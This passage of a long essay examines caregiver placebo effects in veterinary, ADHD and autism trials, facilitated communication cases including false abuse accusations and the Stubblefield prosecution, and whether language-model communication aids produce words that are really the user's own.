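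The researchers counted an owner as mistaken for reporting improvement when the force had not improved, or no change when it had worsened. The paper's abstract gives the rate of these mistakes as 39.7%, but the main text, quoted in SkeptVet's *Caregiver Placebo Effects* (2012), gives it as 56.9%, or 33 of the 58 dogs. The main text uses 39.7% for vets watching the dogs walk, so the abstract probably gives the vets' figure by mistake.

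What the study shows depends on which figure is right, because the definition counts only mistakes in the hopeful direction. With 46 unchanged dogs and five that got worse, an owner who chose "better", "same" or "worse" at random would make a hopeful mistake about 32% of the time: (46 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3) / 58. A rate of 39.7% would be only slightly worse than guessing, but 56.9% would show a clear hopeful bias. The mistakes also became more frequent as the trial went on.

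Regression to the mean, which complicates the autism trials, is a weaker explanation here. If owners had enrolled their dogs during a bad spell, the dogs should have put more weight on the painful leg as the spell passed, but the average force did not change. Their pain could still have eased in ways a force plate doesn't detect.

Owners' ratings also depend on the questionnaire. Simon, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying placebo and trial participation effects on cognitive outcome measures*, followed 21 old dogs with signs of dementia who received placebo capsules for up to six months. On one questionnaire, the owners reported a large improvement after a month (0.93), most of which remained at six months (0.76). On another, the same owners reported an improvement of 0.65 after a month, but it had disappeared by the third month. A general wish for good news should have affected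 both questionnaires, so something about the questions must matter too.

Laboratory staff also tested the dogs away from their owners, for example on whether a dog could fetch a treat from a clear tube without bumping into it. None of the tests showed a significant change. But scores on the tube test rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, and with so few dogs, a change of that size could be real. The dogs might have been getting used to the test or improving slightly.

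Good news about a treatment may raise expectations among everyone in a trial. *Frunevetmab, a felinized anti‐nerve growth factor monoclonal antibody* tested a drug for arthritic cats after promising early results. Owners in the placebo group reported more improvement than those in the earlier studies. The researchers suggest that owners or vets had heard about those results, though the trial was also larger and longer.

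### A test score that parents could not influence

*Placebo by Proxy in Neonatal Randomized Controlled Trials* made a similar check in humans, following up very premature babies who had received either a drug intended to protect the brain or a placebo. When the children were five, the researchers asked parents which they thought their child had received and compared the answers with the children's scores on an intelligence test. The average score was 98.4 both for the 73 children whose parents thought it was the drug and for the 35 whose parents thought it was the placebo.

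After adjustment for differences between the groups, the first group scored 1.3 points higher, with a plausible range from 3 points lower to nearly 6 higher. That narrowly missed the researchers' standard for calling the groups equivalent. Still, the parents' beliefs had no obvious connection with standardised test results. All the parents whose babies had a major brain haemorrhage, blood poisoning or a serious bowel disease thought their child had received the drug. The researchers suggest this may reflect how strongly the parents of the sickest babies hoped for an effective treatment. But doctors had done a great deal for those babies, and parents could have taken that as a sign that their child was getting the drug.

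### Are professionals more accurate?

In the dog study, vets made hopeful mistakes less often than owners, whose rate was 57%. According to the passage quoted by SkeptVet, vets made them about 40% of the time when they watched a dog walk, 45% when they watched it trot, 26% when they judged its posture, and 31% when they judged its willingness to lift the opposite leg. Their training and experience might be expected to give them a wider lead over owners, especially in judging a trot.

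Vets did better in *Evaluation of the effect of cannabidiol administration*, a placebo-controlled trial in dogs with mobility problems. Some scores improved while the dogs were on placebo, which the researchers attribute to a caregiver placebo effect, but the vets' assessments did not improve significantly. This suggests that professionals are sometimes, but not reliably, more sceptical than owners.

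Teachers seem neutral in the ADHD trials largely because they do not know who is being treated. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues no longer count teachers as blinded when a treatment takes place at school. In *Are There Placebo Effects in the Medication Treatment of Children*, a 2009 review of research on ADHD, Waschbusch, Pelham and colleagues concluded that parents and teachers both tend to rate a child more favourably when they believe the child has taken a stimulant, and to credit the drug with improvements even when the child has not taken it. They found little evidence that placebos changed the children themselves. A teacher usually has less at stake than a parent, so hope is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Knowing that a child is on medication also gives an adult a reason to expect better behaviour.

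Professionals also have trouble recognising that their own treatment is failing. In *A Lab Test and Algorithms for Identifying Clients at Risk for Treatment Failure* (2005), Hannan, Lambert and colleagues asked psychotherapists to predict which of their clients would end up worse than when they started. The therapists hardly ever predicted this and missed almost all the clients who did get worse. A formula based on the clients' questionnaire answers identified most of those clients.

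The therapists may not have been wishful about any particular client, because only a small minority get worse and predicting that one client will be fine is usually correct. But a therapist who predicts this for every client will never notice the ones who need a different treatment. A school that asks its specialist whether an AI tutor is harming any pupils could get equally confident reassurance. The formula worked because adults in therapy can fill in a questionnaire about themselves, which many dependents cannot do.

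### What the blinded raters may have missed

Parents may be right even when blinded raters disagree with them. In *Editorial Perspective* (2025), van der Oord, Dekkers and colleagues consider why parents report fewer ADHD symptoms after parent training when blinded raters do not. Some of their explanations assume that the parents are mistaken, for instance because improvement in one kind of behaviour makes everything else look better. They also argue that the blinded measures could be at fault.

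More than half of those measures came from classrooms, where nobody had changed how adults handled the child, so a parent could be right that mornings have become easier even if the teacher sees no difference. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Four of the behavioural trials sent trained, blinded observers into the home, and their ratings did not show significant effects either. But such visits are usually short and often miss the morning and evening routines, when many parents say behaviour is worst. A child may also behave differently with a stranger in the room.

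Van der Oord and colleagues add that some observation methods are unreliable, giving different scores from one occasion to the next. Random error widens the spread of scores, which shrinks the measured effect size. If a measure has reliability *r*, where 1 is perfect and 0 is pure noise, the effect it shows is roughly the true effect multiplied by √*r*. Suppose behavioural treatments truly had an effect of 0.40. Noise alone could reduce this to the measured 0.02 only if the reliability were (0.02 / 0.40)², or 0.0025, which is almost pure noise, so noise alone cannot explain the measured gap. But the plausible range for the blinded effect extends up to 0.34, which a reliability of 0.72 would produce, so noise and chance together might explain it.

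Two trials in which many children also took ADHD medication may have hidden part of the benefit too. When Sonuga-Barke and colleagues excluded them, the effect in blinded ratings rose to 0.15 but was still not significant. Sonuga-Barke had received royalties from a parent-training manual, so he had no obvious reason to want a small effect.

Instruments have limits too. In *Effect of analgesic therapy on clinical outcome measures*, Malek, Sample and colleagues (2012) gave 49 dogs with arthritic hips one of three painkillers or a placebo. According to Moreau, Lussier and colleagues (2013), in *Does a placebo effect really occur in dogs afflicted by hip osteoarthritis*, the results implied that researchers using a force plate would need more than 450 dogs to detect the benefit of treatment. They also questioned how Malek and colleagues had chosen the dogs, and disputed their suggestion that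 even the force measurements had shown a placebo effect. In a later trial, *Short-Term Effects of Meloxicam and Marine-Based Fatty Acid Compounds*, even the established anti-inflammatory drug meloxicam failed to beat placebo on the main force measure over four weeks. The owners' questionnaires, by contrast, showed some improvement in dogs taking the fatty acids.

The owners may have been mistaken, or they may have noticed something the force plate doesn't measure. *Does grapiprant reduce osteoarthritic pain in dogs?* cites research that found no correlation between owners' pain scores and force measurements, and suggests that the two capture different aspects of pain. For example, a dog can still limp across a laboratory but have started climbing the stairs again at home. A force plate provides good evidence about limping but weaker evidence about whether the dog is more comfortable.

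Caregivers sometimes notice a problem before anyone else does. Czerniak and colleagues describe research on Alzheimer's disease in which some caregivers gave a gloomier account than the patients themselves, and those patients were more likely to develop apathy within a year. Czerniak and colleagues treat the gloomier account as a bias that might affect the patient. It seems at least as likely that the caregivers had noticed the first signs of apathy.

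The parent-training trials provide the best evidence that parents do not exaggerate everything. Daley, van der Oord and colleagues extended the 2013 analysis to other outcomes, and van der Oord and colleagues report that the closest raters and the blinded raters found similar effects on behaviour problems such as defiance. A parent who wanted the training to look successful would presumably have exaggerated the improvement in defiance too. *The management of ADHD in children and adolescents*, guidance from a European group of ADHD specialists, accordingly says that blinded ratings support parent training for defiance and for better parenting, but not for the core symptoms of ADHD.

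Van der Oord and colleagues suggest that changing parents' perceptions may itself be a goal of treatment. This is sensible for parent training, because a mother and her restless son both benefit when she becomes less critical of him, even if he is as restless as before. It would be a poor defence of a neurofeedback headset, because a parent could become more patient without buying one, and the child would still have spent dozens of hours in front of a screen.

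## Case histories of missed harm and of belief that survived refutation

Researchers can measure fairly well in a trial how much of a child's time a useless headset wastes. They are much less likely to catch a rare disaster, because they choose their questionnaires in advance and usually follow only a few dozen families for a few weeks. Evidence of such disasters comes from court records, news reports and the accounts of people involved. These sources also help explain why people often continue a practice after it has failed a test.

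### The Wendrow family

Thal and Julian Wendrow, of West Bloomfield, Michigan, had a severely autistic daughter who hardly spoke. *Thal Wendrow, et al v. Michigan Dept. of Human Svcs., et al* (Hood, 2013), a federal appeals court opinion in the family's later lawsuit, recounts their case. The girl began FC in the sixth grade. Nobody else in her school district used it, but her parents hoped it would let her communicate. There was no evidence that she had learned to read. With a facilitator supporting her arm, she was soon in mainstream classes and apparently doing the same work as her classmates. According to Time's *A Controversial Autism Therapy Unravels a Family*, which draws on a Detroit Free Press investigation, she could not put on her coat without help but was typing about her plans to become a college professor.

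Her parents strongly believed that FC had helped her. The school's testing supported them, finding that she read at an eighth-grade level, but she had taken the test with a facilitator, so it had the same flaw as her essays.

In September 2007 she started high school with new facilitators who had less training, and her typing became less coherent. On 27 November, with an aide facilitating, she supposedly typed that her father was sexually abusing her. The aide told the girl's teacher, who immediately sat down with her and obtained similar statements. Because the teacher already knew what the aide had reported, these statements were not independent confirmation, though they may have looked like it.

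Investigators interviewed the girl two days later through the same aide. The typed answers misspelled her father's and brother's names, misidentified her grandmother and mentioned relatives who did not exist. According to one answer, she had typed a message to her mother about the abuse at the age of six, years before she first typed anything. Police searched the house and found no evidence of a crime, and the rooms did not match her description. Some officers recognised mistakes in her statement, but the investigation continued.

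On 5 December, the girl supposedly typed that her parents had visited her foster home at three in the morning and planned to flee with her to South Africa. One answer named "Bossy" as her sister, though she had no sister. The family alleges that one of the adults deleted this answer and that they tried again until they had the version the police received, in which "Bossy" was her father's sister. Police arrested both parents that day. Thal spent five days in jail and Julian eighty, and the children were away from their parents for 106 days. Investigators questioned the girl's thirteen-year-old brother for four hours, and he denied the abuse throughout. A social worker took the girl for a gynaecological examination without her parents' permission. The nurse who examined her testified that she had told prosecutors she could not say the findings indicated assault.

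Relatives had repeatedly tried to tell the social worker to check the messages by using a facilitator who did not know about the allegations or could not hear the questions. She did not return their calls. The woman who had trained the family and the school in facilitated communication (FC) still supported the method, but she pressed for the same precautions. Nobody took them until a court hearing after the arrests. Someone asked the girl simple questions while her facilitators were out of the room, then brought them back to help her answer. She typed mostly gibberish and got nothing right. Prosecutors tried for a few more weeks to communicate with her, then dropped the charges because she could not testify. The family later received a $1.8 million settlement from the police department, according to Reason's *Justice Denied*.

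Everyone could see the harm done by the false accusation. Tests in 2008 put the girl's communication and daily-living skills at about the level of a three-year-old, so she had probably also spent three years of middle school on academic work she could not follow, when she still needed help with her coat. This loss was almost impossible to notice because parents and teachers who read her essays had every reason to think she was thriving.

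The investigators had no stake in her schoolwork, so parental hope doesn't explain their mistakes. They had what looked like a child reporting rape and could not responsibly ignore it. Disabled children are about four times as likely as others to suffer abuse, according to research cited in The Daily Orange's *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing* (2016). Dismissing every facilitated allegation would therefore leave some abused children unprotected. With a blinded test, the investigators could have learned early on whether to rely on the typing. A failed test would not have ruled out abuse, but it would have shown that they needed other evidence.

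Similar accusations had been public for years. Education Week (1994) reported at least 22 known cases since 1990 in which a disabled child had apparently accused someone of sexual abuse through a facilitator. *False Allegations of Abuse*, a list on a website run by critics of facilitated communication, includes later cases in which a Florida man spent 35 days in jail and another man was held for almost ten months. Prosecutors dropped the second man's case when the facilitators refused a controlled test.

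These cases prove that FC can lead to false accusations, but a family can't use them to estimate how likely one is. Nobody knows how many accusations there were, because family courts seal their records, and calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people used FC. Journalists also have more reason to write about a father in jail than about a family whose typing sessions pass uneventfully.

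### A facilitator who accepted the result

In 1992, Janyce Boynton was facilitating for a sixteen-year-old girl in Maine when they typed accusations of sexual abuse against the girl's parents. Boynton had learned FC at a two-day workshop that was mostly lectures. She told The Daily Orange that she practised on other attendees, not on anyone who couldn't speak, and that the instructor then certified everyone.

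She says the accusations arose because one belief led to another. Facilitators knew that disabled children were at higher risk of abuse, and their trainers told them that FC users trusted facilitators to help them speak out. She told The Daily Orange that this makes a facilitator feel like the only person the user can rely on. She became protective and began to wonder about abuse. When the accusation appeared on the keyboard, she reacted with alarm, as anyone would who thought a girl was confiding in her, and her alarm made the matter seem more serious. She was also talking, asking questions and checking whether the girl was looking at the keys, so she lost track of her own hand.

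Boynton followed published guidelines intended to reduce self-deception, according to The NESS (2012), a neurologist's blog. They did not protect her, probably because a facilitator can't correct steering she doesn't feel.

A blinded test showed that she had written the messages. "And it's just you," she said of that moment, describing how hard it was to admit that she had been talking to herself all that time. She soon gave up FC and has campaigned against it for many years.

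Boynton's case was different partly because of her honesty and partly because of Phil Worden, the children's guardian ad litem (a person appointed by a court to represent a child's interests). In *Call for a Rigorous and Scrupulous Investigation of FC/S2C/RPM*, she credits him with pushing for a test as soon as he heard about the case, while she still believed in FC. The Wendrows' daughter also had a guardian ad litem, to whom the FC trainer explained the precautions, but no one ever contacted an independent facilitator. A judge can also call for a test. *What Happens when FC-Generated Allegations of Abuse Get to Court?* describes a 2025 trial in Northern Cyprus that included a message-passing test after a mother, acting as her son's facilitator, had accused her former husband of abuse.

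The test was also about Boynton's own typing. A facilitator who reads that others have failed can suppose they were badly trained, but it is harder to explain away a wrong answer she has just helped to type. Boynton also probably had less to lose than a parent. She lost a method and, as she saw it, a close relationship with a student. A mother in her position might have had to accept that none of the conversations she thought she had had with her child were real.

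Facilitators at the O.D. Heck Center in New York had changed their minds before her. They were devastated when controlled tests showed that they were choosing the letters, and they decided to speak publicly about it, according to *Interviews with former facilitators*, another page on the critics' website. These examples suggest that taking part in a test can persuade sincere believers. But they may give too hopeful a picture, because a list of former facilitators leaves out people who fail a test and keep believing, as well as those who quietly stop.

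### Anna Stubblefield and D.J.

Anna Stubblefield was a philosophy professor and department chair at Rutgers University. After she showed a film about FC in class, a student asked whether FC might help his younger brother. The brother, whom the court calls D.J., had severe cerebral palsy, did not speak and needed help with every part of daily life. A court had appointed the student and their mother as D.J.'s guardians. *State of New Jersey v. Marjorie Anna Stubblefield* (Koblitz, 2017), an appeals court opinion, reports that Stubblefield began sessions with D.J. in 2009. At first his mother or brother was present, but eventually she saw him alone in her office.

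She became convinced that D.J. was far more intelligent than his diagnosis suggested. She helped him attend conferences and audit a Rutgers course. In May 2011 she told his family that she and D.J. had had sex and were in love, and D.J., typing with her help, appeared to agree.

D.J.'s brother then ran a test that the investigators in Michigan had not, asking about relatives whom D.J. knew and Stubblefield supposedly did not. When he asked "Who is Georgia?", the typed answer was that Georgia had worked for their mother "in high school". When he asked "Who is Sally?", the answer was that Georgia was "mom's little nephew's ki", with the last word unfinished. The brother judged both answers wrong, because Georgia was his aunt's sister and Sally was another name for her. Stubblefield judged them right, because Georgia was "kin" and had looked after D.J. when he was of high-school age.

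Stubblefield could also point out that the second answer correctly connected Sally with Georgia, but the brother had just asked about Georgia, so anyone guessing might have repeated the name. Open questions about a family leave a lot of room to interpret the answer afterward. There would have been less to argue about if the brother had asked for one specific fact and agreed with Stubblefield beforehand on what would count as correct.

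The family told her to stop contacting D.J. and eventually complained to Rutgers, which alerted prosecutors. A jury convicted her of aggravated sexual assault in 2015, and the judge sentenced her to twelve years. The appeals court reversed the conviction because the jury had not heard important defence evidence. Rosemary Crossley, who pioneered FC, had assessed D.J. for twelve hours over three days and reported that he answered 43 of 45 scored questions correctly without physical support.

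Luck is very unlikely to explain that score. If every question had offered only two choices, someone guessing would get at least 43 right about once in 34 billion attempts. Either D.J. knew the answers or something about the procedure influenced his responses. Crossley had held the answering devices herself. She said that she had no stand of the right height and that she kept the devices steady. The trial judge watched the video and thought that she had held a device close to the hand D.J. favoured, then pulled it away once he hit it. The appeals judges wanted a jury to decide. They did not endorse FC, and Stubblefield did not challenge the ruling that it was too unreliable to use as scientific evidence.

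In 2018 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and admitted that she should have known D.J. was legally unable to consent. She was sentenced to the nearly two years she had already served in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Professor who assaulted disabled man gets time served*. D.J.'s family won a $4 million civil judgment against her.

Stubblefield was D.J.'s facilitator, judged his intelligence and wanted the relationship. Any objection from him would have had to go through her. His family discovered what was happening only because she told them, and anyone who believed the typed messages would have believed he was happy. The harm can therefore be worst when the messages are most reassuring. Other facilitators have also harmed people who relied on them. *FC and the Legal System*, also from the critics' website, mentions sexual assaults and one documented case of manslaughter.

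Stubblefield had known about the evidence against facilitated communication (FC). Her essay *Sound and Fury* (Stubblefield, 2011) discusses nine American studies in which FC users failed. She argued that continued opposition to FC functions as hate speech when it questions users' intelligence without good grounds, because it undermines their freedom to express themselves. She cited an Australian review in which four of six people had passed, later favourable studies, and FC users who had learned to type independently. She dismissed the laboratory experiments on facilitators because the students in them had little or no training.

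Some of this is reasonable, since professionals have underestimated disabled people and untrained students are not experienced facilitators. But once a person believes that doubting a message oppresses its author, asking for a test begins to look like an insult. Elizabeth Bonker, a prominent speller, similarly says that calls for such tests show a lack of respect for disabled people. Many people might find a test insulting, but for D.J. the alternative was to let Stubblefield decide whether he had consented.

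### Telepathy and a bestselling novel

The host of *The Telepathy Tapes*, briefly the most popular podcast in the United States in early 2025, presented a familiar sign of facilitator control as evidence of mind-reading. KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* describes demonstrations in which the host showed a speller and a facilitator different things, and the speller typed what the facilitator had seen.

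Telepathy and facilitator control both predict that answer, so the demonstration isn't evidence for one over the other. To help separate them, a third person could look at the picture while the facilitator, who has not seen it, holds the board. A speller who reads minds should still have a chance of getting the answer from the third person, whereas a facilitator who is choosing the letters could only guess. Without this change, families can treat every failed authorship test as evidence of telepathy.

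The dispute over *Upward Bound*, a novel by Woody Brown, is about words whose authorship is harder to check. The book became an immediate bestseller when it was released in March 2026. On 1 April Brown, who is autistic, appeared on the *Today* show with his mother, Mary. She spoke in complete sentences that she said were his. As far as viewers could see, the letters he typed did not match her words and often looked like gibberish. Critics also noted that she had worked as a script analyst in Hollywood. The Browns did not respond to KFF Health News.

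The broadcast gives good reason to doubt that the sentences Brown's mother spoke on air came from the letters he was typing. It is weaker evidence about who wrote the novel, which was produced elsewhere over a much longer time, and his mother's profession shows only that she might have been able to write one. Readers can't settle the question by examining the novel, because fiction has no correct answers to check. Brown could settle it by conveying a few simple facts that his mother doesn't know.

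deBoer, in *We Have to Hold the Line Against the Cruel Pseudoscience*, complained that press coverage described the doubts too mildly, as if a few sceptics merely questioned whether a severely autistic man could write a novel. His complaint is justified insofar as the main doubt concerns the method. People can think that Brown is intelligent and still want to know who chose the words.

### What spellers and families say they gained

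Noah Simmons, seventeen, has spent two years learning to spell and type. "Im a new person," he typed to a KFF Health News reporter while his mother, Tracy, held the keyboard. He typed that he had friends, went climbing and could have a conversation, and ended with "I have a say. Im human now." At a climbing centre, the reporter watched him get almost to the top of a wall, slide down and high-five his instructor. His mother then held up a laminated alphabet, and he jabbed at the letters to say he was going to "crush it again".

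He seemed in control while he spelled, but when his mother stopped prompting him or holding the board, he often got lost and signalled that he needed help. She acknowledges that whoever holds a board could be steering the spelling, and says he can type independently for short periods.

Some of this family's gains would be real even if Tracy were choosing every letter. Noah does climb, and he may also benefit from a mother who expects more of him and takes him to more places. But he has "a say" only if the words are his. If they are not, his mother could be arranging his life around wishes he does not have, while both of them appear happier.

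Bonker has been spelling for 23 years. When the reporter asked why she could not communicate without her mother holding the keyboard, she typed that she could in some settings, but not in interviews with strangers. That may be true, and anxiety is a plausible reason, but outsiders then have to take her ability on trust. Jaswal, who led the eye-tracking study, says only a handful of the couple of hundred spellers he has met can type independently.

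Other parents object to the same methods. Amy Lutz, a historian at the University of Pennsylvania, has a 27-year-old son whom she describes as profoundly autistic. She says that spelling turns someone like him into "a puppet" and that people put through it miss out on evidence-based education. She presumably wants to hear from her son as much as any other mother does, so that longing doesn't determine whether a parent supports spelling.

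### Unproven medical treatments

Families disappointed by conventional medicine have tried hyperbaric oxygen chambers, in which a child breathes oxygen under pressure, and chelation, which uses drugs to remove metals from the body. KFF Health News also lists special diets, camel's milk, broccoli extract and stem cell injections that parents obtain at great expense in Panama and India. An infusion or injection exposes a child to physical risks that a change of diet usually doesn't. Treatment abroad can use up money the family needs for years of care. Any of these treatments can take time the child might have spent at school or in a therapy with better evidence.

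Parents can easily miss these harms because they often try several remedies at once. Audrey Brumback, a child neurologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says there is little evidence behind any of these treatments, and that when a child improves it is hard to know which one worked or whether the child grew out of the problem. Likewise, if a child starts a diet, a supplement and a course of injections in one month and then sleeps badly, a hopeful parent can blame the one they care least about.

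In September 2025, the White House promoted leucovorin for autism. The drug is used in some cancer care and for an extremely rare genetic condition. Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, said it could help 50% to 60% of autistic children. Brumback's comment that there is little evidence applies to leucovorin too.

Makary's figure would be impressive only if far fewer children improved without the drug. In the oxytocin trial's lead-in, 48% of children met the researchers' standard for improvement after three weeks on placebo. The two percentages may rest on different definitions of improvement, so subtracting one from the other could mislead. But about half of parents could still report that their child was better on a drug with no effect on autism, and an official who has promised roughly that result gives them a reason to credit the drug.

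### Parents and practitioners on a federal committee

Families who distrust their own impressions can turn to public bodies for an independent judgement. One such body in the United States is the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee (IACC), which advises the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). On 28 January 2026, HHS announced 21 new members chosen by its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Their HHS biographies describe eleven as parents of an autistic child. Bonker and another member, Caden Larson, are spellers who also work for organisations that promote spelling. A third member is a certified practitioner of Spelling to Communicate, and a fourth is the mother of a man who recently began to spell. The new members also include doctors who treat autistic patients with biomedical approaches, one of whom has published on hyperbaric treatment.

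Parents belong on such a committee because they know things about daily care that a laboratory scientist may never see. But several members would be judging methods that they use, sell or credit with giving them back a child. Their appointment gives them influence over rules meant to protect other families from what may be the same mistake.

At the committee's first public session, on 28 April, three members besides Bonker said their nonspeaking adult children were learning to communicate by spelling. The committee passed a resolution, partly in Bonker's words, that called "robust" communication programmes essential. KFF Health News describes the resolution as a call for the department to pay for assisted-spelling training for autistic people who want it.

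A draft of the committee's strategic plan, dated 17 July, went further. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), which represents speech-language pathologists among others, quotes and criticises the draft in its *Comments on the IACC Strategic Plan, 2026–2028* (2026). The draft refers to "text-based and letter-based communication approaches" that typically involve a trained partner, often a parent, but does not name FC or the Rapid Prompting Method. It recommends that public programmes support continued access to a method when "individualized, experience-based evidence" suggests that it works for the person, and that they not exclude any method as a category.

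For a parent who holds the letterboard, "experience-based evidence" could mean the parent's own impression. The Wendrows had plenty of such evidence, including good schoolwork. The committee could reasonably want to avoid cutting off someone who really can communicate, and the draft says no agency would have to endorse a particular method. But checking each person's authorship could protect those people, and the quoted standard does not clearly require it.

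ASHA warned that the proposed rule could prevent states, schools and clinicians from refusing methods in which nobody has verified who is writing. It was particularly concerned about health care, where a patient may use a communication method to report pain, consent to treatment or refuse it. A hospital that accepted facilitated messages without checking who wrote them might treat a patient according to the facilitator's wishes.

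ASHA's own case has two weaknesses. It told the committee that controlled research on "facilitator-dependent techniques" already existed and had failed to show that disabled people were the authors, citing the 2026 review by Schlosser and colleagues. That is a fair description of the research on FC, but the review found no adequate authorship test of the newer methods, so the draft was right that missing studies do not prove a method ineffective. ASHA also wanted speech-language pathologists to lead communication assessments, which would benefit its members. Neither weakness undermines its request that someone verify authorship before anyone uses a message to make a medical decision.

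Parents have also taken the dispute to courts and legislatures. The Pennsylvania case over a student's letterboard was a lawsuit against the Lower Merion School District. New York State Senator Patricia Fahy added a requirement to a disability rights bill that public payments go to "verified" communication methods that ensure the patient's autonomy, and supporters of spelling scorned her for it. In March 2026, mainstream autism experts and advocates set up an independent committee to counter Kennedy's. Lutz spoke against spelling at its meeting, so families looking for neutral advice now have two committees that both give a voice to parents with strong convictions.

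## AI communication aids and the question of whose words they produce

The disputed messages in facilitated communication and assisted spelling could have come from either the disabled person or the helper. A communication aid that uses a language model adds another possible source, one that can produce fluent text on almost any subject. With such an aid, a message may not be the user's own even if nobody steers their arm or the letterboard.

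### From predicted words to ready-made replies

Developers put language models into communication aids mainly to save time. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that people speak at more than 150 words a minute, whereas someone who selects letters with a switch or by eye movement may manage only two. The conversation has often moved to another topic before a slow typist finishes an answer.

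Word prediction gives the most modest help, and the person still builds the sentence. A person types "I want to g" and the aid offers "go", "get" and "give". Older aids relied on statistics about which words tend to follow each other, and large language models make better guesses. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) cites research in which predictions sped people up or slowed them down, depending on when the predictions appeared and how the person typed.

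Other systems expand a few letters or words into a sentence. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes SpeakFaster, which turns abbreviations typed by eye movement into full phrases, including phrases the user has never typed. KWickChat generates sentences from a few keywords, details about the user, and what the other person has just said. From "tired" and "home", such a system might produce "I'm tired, can we go home?" or "I was tired when I got home." The user has to notice which one is right.

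A model can also write the whole reply. Lingraphica, which makes communication aids, offers an app called Conversations. The app's AI reads a live transcript of what people are saying and generates responses for the user to choose from. The company reports that users in early testing could answer more quickly at the doctor's office. Frisch and colleagues describe systems that might also use a camera or recognise who is talking, but say researchers still need to find out whether users and the people around them want these features.

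### Two bits and a fluent answer

Suppose a father asks his nine-year-old son Leo, who cannot read, how swimming was. Leo's tablet picks up the question and shows four pictures, each of which plays a spoken reply when he presses it: "It was fun!", "The water was cold", "I'm tired now" and "Can we go again?"

One bit of information is enough to answer a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among four replies supplies at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If Leo had typed "the water was cold" himself, he would have chosen 18 characters, each from 26 letters and a space, which is up to 18 × log₂ 27, or about 86 bits. The real figure is much lower because English is predictable. Still, someone typing at random would almost never produce that sentence, while someone pressing these pictures at random produces a good sentence every time.

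Over ten questions, Leo would supply at most 20 bits, enough to select one of 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible conversations, all of which could sound sensible. Two bits per answer is the maximum. If he always presses the top left picture, his father learns nothing from the press. If he presses at random, he determines which sentence the tablet speaks but reveals nothing about what he thought of the pool.

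Suppose his father thinks there is a 50% chance that Leo understands the replies. He assumes that a child who didn't understand would give a sensible answer only one time in ten, which might be fair for a board of unrelated pictures. On that assumption, he should be 91% sure that Leo understands after one sensible answer (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)) and 99% sure after two. But with these four replies, a child who understands nothing will also give a sensible answer every time, so the correct figure is still 50% however many answers the father hears.

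Even without hope, the father could make this mistake just by misjudging what random pressing would sound like, and few people have experience with a device that makes random pressing sound good. Hope can then keep him from correcting the mistake. If the tablet speaks "The water was cold" after a session in a heated pool, he can decide that Leo meant the showers.

A message can contain very little information and still be entirely the speaker's own. Someone who says yes to a marriage proposal, for example, supplies one bit. If Leo understands the four replies and picks the one that is true, he has told his father something, but his father can't judge from the fluency of the sentence whether Leo did this.

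### How far the comparison with FC holds

*AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) argues that some uses of language models resemble facilitated communication (FC). The paper uses casuistry, a method of settling a new ethical question by comparing it with a similar case that people have already judged. Here the judged case is FC, and the new one is an aid in which another person, or the aid itself, prompts the language model.

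They simulated two such aids with ChatGPT. In the first, a friend chats about the rain and a night out on Friday, and ChatGPT answers each remark with no input from a user. It calls rain cosy but a bit gloomy, and a pub crawl with a quiz "the perfect mix of fun and challenge". The replies contain nothing about the supposed speaker, not even whether she likes pubs, though someone overhearing might think it was a good chat.

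In the second simulation, the researchers gave ChatGPT a short profile of a woman who lives in Mansfield and likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City. Each time they typed "next", it produced a friendly remark in her name. In one, it called Mansfield "a pretty cool place to live", although the profile had said only that she lived there. The word "next" contains no information about what she wants to say, so the user would supply zero bits. The remarks sound more personal than those in the first simulation only because somebody had written the profile.

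Griffiths and colleagues distinguish a user who understands a generated message and chooses it from one who doesn't understand what the aid is producing, and they do not claim that every aid with a language model would become "techno-FC". Their simulations involved no disabled people or actual communication aids, so they show what the software can do but not how often it misleads families.

The comparison is weakest on motive, because a facilitator badly wants the person to communicate and a language model has no such hopes. But a caregiver's hopes can still affect the message. A mother who writes in the profile that her son loves trains may later hear the tablet say "I love trains!" and feel that he has confirmed it, when the tablet has only repeated her belief in the first person. The cards in the Korean study depended on parents in the same way. If the mother also helps her son choose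 a reply, she may guide him to the one that makes most sense to her and then attribute it to him.

Her questions can influence the replies too. If she asks whether the bus driver was unkind, a system that builds its suggestions from her words will probably offer at least one about an unkind driver. If he then pressed that suggestion at random, she could mistake it for his own complaint.

In one respect, AI could make the problem harder to notice than it was in FC. In the Wendrow case, the facilitators' ignorance showed in mistakes such as invented relatives. A language model that lacks a fact can instead produce a vague but well-written sentence, which a listener has much less reason to doubt.

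In another respect, AI should make it easier to establish what happened, because software, unlike a facilitator, can record the profile, every suggestion it offered and every press. Such a record would show that Leo never typed "The water was cold" and that three other replies were available, though it couldn't show whether he understood the sentence.

### Conversation as joint work

One objection to this line of criticism is that everyone speaks with some help from others. Friends finish each other's sentences, and a good question can help someone form a new thought. Researchers who study communication aids call this co-construction, the process of working out a conversation's meaning together. Some now consider it less important to establish exactly who authored each part.

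Griffiths and colleagues accept that conversation is joint work, and give the example of a speech therapist who helps a child tell the story behind a photograph. The therapist asks how the child felt that day, and the child selects "nervous" on a communication aid. She asks who the story is about, and the child selects "me". She writes this down and points to someone else in the photograph, and the child adds "Mom". The therapist contributes a great deal to the story, but anyone watching can tell which words were hers and which were the child's.

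A ready-made reply can obscure how much the user contributed. A visitor who hears "I was so nervous, but Mom was there with me!" can't tell whether the child selected three words or pressed one of four pictures. Joint authorship is harmless when everyone involved knows who contributed what and the disabled person can object, but it is risky when a listener attributes the whole sentence to someone who supplied very little of it.

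The researchers also worry about learning. A young child who uses an aid may need time and many conversations to discover what they think. If software immediately expands "nervous" into an adult sentence, the child may miss the chance to work out the rest of the thought. Griffiths and colleagues are right that a faster conversation isn't necessarily better for a child who is still learning to converse. But they go too far in saying that a language model could not possibly match the therapist's contribution, since the model in the Korean study already suggested things for parents to say next.

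### Users who can refuse a suggestion

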